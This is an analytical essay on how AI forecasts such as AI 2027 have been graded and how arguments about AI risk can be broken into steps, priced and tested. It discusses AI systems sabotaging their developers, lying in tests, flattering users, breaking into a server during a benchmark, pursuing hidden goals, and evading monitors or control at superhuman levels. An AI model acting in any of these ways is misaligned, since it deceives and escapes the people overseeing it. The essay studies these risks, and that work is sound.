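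Most of these people already expected fast progress and took AI risk seriously. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is broader, with AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have excellent records in forecasting world events. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

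Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. The largest error came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

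Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is fair for capabilities and revenue, but the results provide less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because nearly all the questions depend on how fast AI advanced over the same 18 months. Had progress been slow, the superforecasters might have come first and *AI 2027* last, with the same skill. Superforecasters often start from past outcomes, which worked well in the geopolitical tournament but probably makes forecasters adjust too slowly when a trend speeds up. Their caution was right on some questions, such as employment and economic output, where most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect by now.

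### Other scenarios and predictions

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), helped build his reputation as a forecaster. No single pace multiplier describes its accuracy well, because it predicted some developments too late and others too early. AI won at Diplomacy after a little over a year instead of the predicted four or so, which gives a multiplier of around 3. The AI propaganda it predicted never came, which gives a multiplier near zero. Averaging the two gives about 1.5 and hides both errors. Kokotajlo has warned against assuming that *AI 2027* will do as well, because the earlier scenario didn't have to predict an intelligence explosion.

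In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, a grader on an online forum assessed eight of its main claims. Three were on track: AI models' skill at office work, growth in effective computing power, and spending on data centres. Two were still open, AGI by 2027 and a formal government AGI project. Two more, about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence, were too early to grade.

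The grader marked one claim wrong, that freely available models would fade and leave the US with a lasting lead. Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind. Another reader objected that the best models were still proprietary and that investors plainly valued the lead. The grader replied that the essay's case for locking down AI companies' secrets depended on the broader claim. The reply seems right, but the disagreement shows how much a verdict on a claim stated in words rather than numbers can depend on how the grader reads it. The grader also said in advance that the verdict would change if the gap grew past about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

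The annual State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record. Its team publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions since 2018, the team counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. With half credit for the partly right ones, it scored 75% on industry but 38% on both geopolitics and investment, which had only four predictions each. *AI 2027* has also been weaker on geopolitics so far, with good predictions about coding and a poor one about the Chinese government. The State of AI team found that it got the timing wrong more often than the direction. For example, it predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war, which had not happened a year later but had by 2022.

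### Grading your own predictions

Most of these graders were assessing their own work. They know what they meant, which helps with vague claims, but they also have a reputation to protect. There is no sign that the AI Futures Project, which publishes its grades in a spreadsheet, simply awards itself high marks. It graded itself more harshly than it needed to on uplift, and more harshly than the outside assessment did on SWE-bench.

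Self-grading causes subtler problems when authors decide what counts after seeing the results. The scenario's biggest miss by August was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen. The team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that this impression came from the sort of people the team talks to, and that the survey was more trustworthy. A team member agreed that people with no other evidence should trust the survey, but said perhaps the team should have left the category out, because public concern doesn't make AI advance faster or slower.

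The suggestion is reasonable for someone using the grades to predict when AGI will arrive, but not for someone judging the whole scenario, which also covers how people respond to AI. The team could avoid the problem by publishing one score for the pace of technology and another for everything else, and deciding which items belong in each before the results come in.

Outsiders can also make a forecast definite before its date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells out what would count as success for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" and what progress should look like on the way. It also argues that the prediction will probably fail. These criteria leave a grader less room to reinterpret the prediction in 2027.

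### Which claims have had a test

A trend is much easier to score than its cause. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered several explanations for rapid progress that spring, including that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but Todd thought that one was probably wrong. METR later estimated that AI caused most of the acceleration by autumn, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. All three could be right about different months. But someone who scored only the trend in spring would have credited *AI 2027* with correctly predicting a feedback loop that may have barely started.

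The claims that make the scenario frightening have had even less of a test.

| Claim in *AI 2027* | Date in the story | Test by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents take over much of the coding at AI companies | Early 2026 | Graded as accurate |
| AI substantially speeds up AI research | From 2026 | Supported by METR's estimate for one company |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong so far |
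| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| An AI has goals its developers didn't intend and sabotages their work | By September 2027 | No direct test |
| A committee votes on whether to keep using that AI | Autumn 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI kills nearly everyone | 2030 | Not yet due |

The AI Futures Project has graded a few passages about the behaviour of Agent-1, an earlier model in the story. Agent-1 flatters its users and sometimes lies in staged tests, but it causes no public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The project named one possible counterexample: in July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this, and the prediction covered only unprompted behaviour, so it is unclear whether it counts. The project also said that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published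 the scenario, which made it an easy prediction.

The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the danger described in the story, but agents that break into a server while working on a benchmark don't necessarily have lasting goals of their own, let alone a plan to deceive their developers for months.

The scenario's two endings are identical until the committee votes in autumn 2027, so even if every prediction up to then came true on the exact day, the grades would give no evidence about which ending is more likely. The same applies to a third story in which Agent-4 turns out to have the goals its developers intended. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that even the start of the intelligence explosion would be hard to call by the end of 2026.

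A fast pace should still raise estimates of the overall risk, because an AI like Agent-4 has to exist before it can take over. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of such an AI by 2030, and a 20% chance that it would take over if it existed. The risk by 2030 is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If the evidence on pace raises the first number to 60%, the risk doubles to 12%. But the 20% should not change unless faster progress also leaves developers less time to make the AI safe.

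## How these methods could improve arguments about AI risk

Governments and companies have to act before events show whether the most frightening claims in *AI 2027* are right, so arguments about AI risk are worth examining now. One common argument is that competition will lead an AI company to deploy a misaligned system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) despite warnings from its own staff. *AI 2027* gives a detailed version of this argument in its account of the committee vote on Agent-4.

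### The argument in five steps

Most people state the argument in one sentence or tell it as a story, which makes it hard to tell exactly where a critic disagrees. The table splits the argument into steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened. The argument covers the years to 2035.

| Step | Kind of premise | Best way to study it | If the step is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company builds an AI that can do nearly all of its AI research | Trend | Forecasting | The company has no such AI to deploy |
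| 2. A rival is less than six months behind | Trend | Forecasting | The company might still deploy the AI, but for other reasons |
| 3. The AI has lasting goals its developers didn't intend | Technical | Experiments on real models | Deploying it is much safer |
| 4. Safety staff find warning signs but no proof | Mostly technical | Experiments on detection | The company may deploy the AI without knowing the danger |
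| 5. The company's leaders deploy it anyway | Human decision | Games | The company avoids or postpones the danger |

The claim that a company will deploy a dangerous AI depends on steps 1, 3 and 5. Steps 2 and 4 matter more for choosing a remedy. If leaders would ignore warnings even without a rival, a treaty to end the race won't stop them. If there are no warnings, the company needs better tests more than braver managers.

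### What the arithmetic can hide

The chance that all five steps happen is the product of their probabilities. For illustration, if each step has a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.6 it is 0.08, and at 0.9 it is 0.59. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.9 might each sound reasonable for any single step, but using one or the other for all five changes the result by a factor of more than seven.

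Multiplication can also make an argument look weaker than it is. If a critic splits each step in two and still gives every part a probability of 0.8, the product falls to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, although the scenario hasn't changed. Each probability also has to be conditional on the earlier steps. The estimate for step 5 should reflect what leaders would do with a rival close behind, rather than how companies usually treat warnings.

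Doubts about the steps of an argument often have a common source. Suppose an argument has five steps, and a reader thinks there is an even chance that the people making it understand AI well. If they do, each step has a probability of 0.9; if they don't, each has a probability of 0.3. The probability that all five steps come true is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 0.30. Multiplying the average probability of each step, 0.6, five times gives only about 0.08, because it ignores that each step that comes true is a reason to trust the argument more, and so to expect the next step.

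Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that "means are misleading" when people's estimates of each step range over several orders of magnitude, because a few combinations of very high estimates can dominate the average. Bates thought it more likely than not that the true risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was below 3%. This is a good reason to publish the whole range, but someone deciding whether to pay for a safeguard should still mostly use the mean, because the expected loss depends on it.

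A bigger omission is the other ways a dangerous AI could get loose. A government might order its use in a war, or thieves might steal it and run it without safeguards. If there are three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.33, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. In practice the routes would share some steps, since all three require a powerful AI with unintended goals. If they share steps 1 and 3, the chance falls to about 0.57.

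If a story has five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 33% likely. Readers can come away feeling that it is about 80% likely if the author doesn't multiply the steps. They can also mistake 33% for the whole risk if a critic multiplies but ignores other routes to the same outcome. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, guesses that if AGI turns out badly, it will be through many smaller failures and not one clear cause. He adds in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, limiting the best models to a few trusted users makes misuse harder but concentrates power.

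### Using the right method for each step

Barak doubts step 3. When current models fail, the failure is usually related to the task. A model might follow an instruction too literally, or break common-sense limits to finish the task, but it rarely pretends to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". While it lasts, developers can use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two will conspire. Barak also points out that models can already carry out long plans. For example, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long.

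This is good evidence about the models of mid-2026, though Barak accepts that scheming could emerge in more capable ones and that testing for it will get harder. In an experiment, one team could train a hidden goal into a model, and a second team could try to find it without knowing what it is. If the second team's success rate fell with each generation of models, that would be a reason to worry about steps 3 and 4. Barak also expects warning signs before anything like Agent-4 appears. If so, step 4 becomes more likely, and the argument depends more on how leaders respond to the warnings.

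Experiments on models can't predict what leaders will do, but games might give some idea. Organisers could give every group the same ambiguous warning about its AI, then tell half the groups that a rival is six months behind and the other half that they have no rival. If both halves deploy the AI equally often, competition probably isn't why they deploy it, at least among these players. Unlike many games of Intelligence Rising, the game should continue well past the decision so that a group that waits can still benefit.

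People often test a step in an argument with the wrong method. A referee's ruling about Agent-4 is no evidence for step 3, and a poll of AI engineers is poor evidence for step 5 unless the engineers know how boards behave under pressure.

### What to publish

A more disciplined version of the argument would come with a short record that lets readers check and change it. The entries below are invented examples.

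| What the author publishes | Example for this argument |
|---|---|
| Assumption log | Step 2 puts the rival within six months. Estimates of China's gap in August 2026 were four and seven months. A year would also be defensible. |
| Alternative ruling at a disputed step | In the main story, the board votes to deploy. In the alternative it waits three months, and the rival has to decide whether to wait too. |
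| Red-team objection and reply | Objection: today's models don't pursue hidden goals. Reply: longer training on open-ended work may change that, but the objection lowers step 3 from 0.8 to 0.6, and the total from 0.33 to 0.25. |
| Dated signpost | By the end of 2027, a court or official inquiry finds that an AI company released a model over its safety team's written objection. |
| What would change the author's mind | If two leading companies each hold back a finished model for six months over safety while a rival moves ahead, step 5 falls to 0.4 and the total to 0.16. |

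The Centre for Future Generations already does part of this by including an assumptions section with each story in *Advanced AI possible futures*. The last row is probably the least common and the most useful, because authors will find it awkward to explain away evidence they named in advance.

Critics can also use the record. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than building one from nothing. A sceptic could keep the five steps and change the numbers, or show that the steps themselves are badly chosen.

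### Finding informative signposts

Good signposts are hard to think of. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find them. An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of a distant outcome, in this case AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The expert then names earlier events that would change that probability, and says how likely each one is and how much difference it would make. The answers form a branching diagram called a *conditional tree*.

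The researchers look for events with a high *value of information*, which measures how much learning the answer would change someone's estimate on average. Suppose someone puts the risk of disaster at 10%. They think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 a company will catch one of its models sabotaging safety research, and that this would raise their estimate to 30%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate has to fall to 5%, because the two possibilities must average out to where they started:

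0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The average change is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. An AI seizing control of nuclear weapons by 2030 might raise the same person's estimate to 90%, but if they think this has only a 1% chance of happening, the average change is about 1.6 points. The sabotage question is therefore the better signpost. To do the calculation, worried people must also say how much a few years without such incidents would reassure them.

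McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned their answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then rated some of these alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm.

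Even the best question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding badly, would have removed only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The best of the popular questions would have removed 0.3%. The sample was tiny, and participants made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The ratings also reflect what participants expect would change their minds, and those expectations may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once questions start to resolve in 2030. In the meantime, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions.

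Signposts matter most where discussion has failed to resolve a disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. But both groups described future evidence that would change their views, so they can later be held to what they said. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their views if someone demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. The worried group would be less worried if years passed without such a demonstration.

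### What two opposing camps agreed on

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen tried something similar with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. They wrote up the result in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher and co-author, wrote the first draft.

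Both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Policymakers can use these points of agreement without first deciding which camp is right.

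Some of their remaining disagreements are good subjects for signposts. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a real job, while the *AI 2027* team thinks some benchmarks are important evidence about automating AI research. Comparing benchmark scores with measured changes in the work of AI companies could settle much of this. The *AI 2027* team also expects very rapid progress once AI does nearly all AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to limit it.

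A signpost for the second disagreement needs a numerical threshold. Both camps expected partial automation to speed up research, "but not dramatically so", and they hadn't agreed what "dramatically" meant. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and either camp could say that this fits its view.

Both camps also agreed that AI would probably still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so if mathematics counts, both camps were too cautious. This is probably evidence for the people who expected faster progress, but nobody had written down beforehand how much such a result should change anyone's view.

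Other disagreements may have no useful signpost before it is too late. Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith than the *AI 2027* team in ways of controlling AI that don't depend on its goals. The team agrees that these can work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Successful control of today's models fits both views, so it doesn't help us tell which is right.

### The case against probabilities

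In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects, but don't want governments to rely on probabilities of human extinction because they see no sound basis for estimating them. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from.

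That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions wouldn't show that their estimates of AI risk are reliable, because scoring barely penalises exaggerated small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, but the other never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first forecaster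 is better.

That figure assumes the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 80,000 forecasts are enough. If every question is also about an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly 1,000 are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". But nobody has 1,000 resolved questions about AI disasters, so in practice they are right.

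Splitting the argument into steps avoids part of their objection. Steps 1 and 2 are the kind of milestones they accept. Step 5 has imperfect precedents in other industries, where managers have sometimes overruled their own engineers. Step 3 has no good precedent. An author can say so and give a wide range for that step, instead of reporting only an overall estimate that obscures the weakest number.

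Uncertainty about the risk also affects arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. When a reader replied that this also requires a judgement about the risk, they answered that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify it first. That is a reasonable rule for a government, but it is about who should carry the burden of proof and doesn't show how large the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, much as robust decision making does.

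Formal procedures can also make guesses look scientific. The calculation 0.8⁵ = 0.33 looks like a result, though all five inputs are opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. An author can reduce this false impression by giving the reason for each number and publishing the full range of results, from 0.08 to 0.59, but some readers will still remember only one figure.

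Defenders of explicit steps can reply, with good reason, that vague arguments contain the same guesses. Someone who says only that "companies under pressure will cut corners, and with AI that could be fatal" has assumed something about all five steps without giving a critic anything definite to dispute. Someone who dismisses the danger as speculative has made assumptions too. If a sceptic puts the combined probability of the five steps below 1%, the steps must average less than about 40%, and the sceptic should say which ones are that unlikely. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects the idea that policymakers can class some risks as "speculative" and then give them low priority.

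### A policy tested as a story

In July 2026, six authors led by Larsen published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 90-page story in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". They had argued that people should test a policy by writing a plausible story in which it works, and *AI 2040* was their own attempt to do so.

The US proposes the deal in 2029, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and both governments stop new training runs while they check. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Research resumes in 2030, and almost all of it is public. The two countries pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and spend the next few years on alignment.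 To discourage cheating, China builds new data centres in Canada and the US builds them in Mongolia, where each could easily lose them if the deal collapsed.

Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, but other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The story can therefore test whether the plan might work if an American president tried it, but not whether a president would try it.

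*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) also compares this plan with the alternatives. It gives Lifland's estimates of how each would turn out if the US tried it starting in early 2029, and the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each is to happen.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
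| B: sabotage China's AI projects to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Unlike most policy proposals, Plan A comes with an estimate that it will probably fail to persuade anyone. By Lifland's estimates, persuasion could still help, because each percentage point of probability that moves from Plan D to Plan A lowers the risk of a takeover by about 0.47 percentage points. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. That ranking depends on believing that a race is very dangerous. Someone who thought a race had a 98% chance of avoiding a takeover would expect Plan A to lower the risk by at most two percentage points, and would probably consider that far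 too little to justify the plan. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

The AI Futures Project has published much of the record that a disciplined argument needs, including a supplement on the scenario's assumptions and another that separates the hopeful parts of the story from the realistic ones. The day after the release, Larsen wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the plan doesn't depend on the date when large-scale training resumes, because the two countries could stay paused for longer. He considered it more important that they can eventually agree on whether thieves could steal the models' weights. Larsen also estimated that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8, and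 asked others to write rival scenarios, including one about an indefinite halt.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, complained that the amount of detail in Plan A creates "a false sense of coherence" and that an author can easily design a scenario to favour an outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that coherence is hard to achieve, because ideas the team liked often turned out to contradict other parts of the plan. These points can both be true, because a consistent scenario can still be very unlikely. The team also admitted that it could have separated its predictions from its recommendations more clearly.

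Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, though he came to think this was because the problem is hard. Mowshowitz answers complaints of this kind by saying that every realistic scenario contains some unlikely events. That is a good defence of incidental details, such as the choice of Mongolia, but not of steps the plan depends on. If the plan needs China's consent, effective inspections, a deal that lasts ten years and a solution to alignment, and each has an 80% chance, all four will happen only 41% of the time.

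Two other criticisms identify decisions that *AI 2040* settled too easily or left out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario explains at length how the two countries would see each other's computing power, but not how they would decide what to do with it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that the plan would be a significant improvement even without more. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Writing the story couldn't reveal this problem, because the team had already decided that Washington would agree. A game could test whether Washington would accept these terms if the American players were free to refuse.

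The plan also leaves step 5 unsolved, with regulators in place of company leaders. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* examines the plan's appendix on how things could go wrong and finds that in these imagined failures the monitoring mostly works but people fail. For example, regulators defer too much to companies, or officials approve a safety case because they want to succeed. Before relying on the plan, a government could ask experienced regulators to play through the approval decision many times, giving some groups a flawed safety case and others a sound one, and count how often they approve each.
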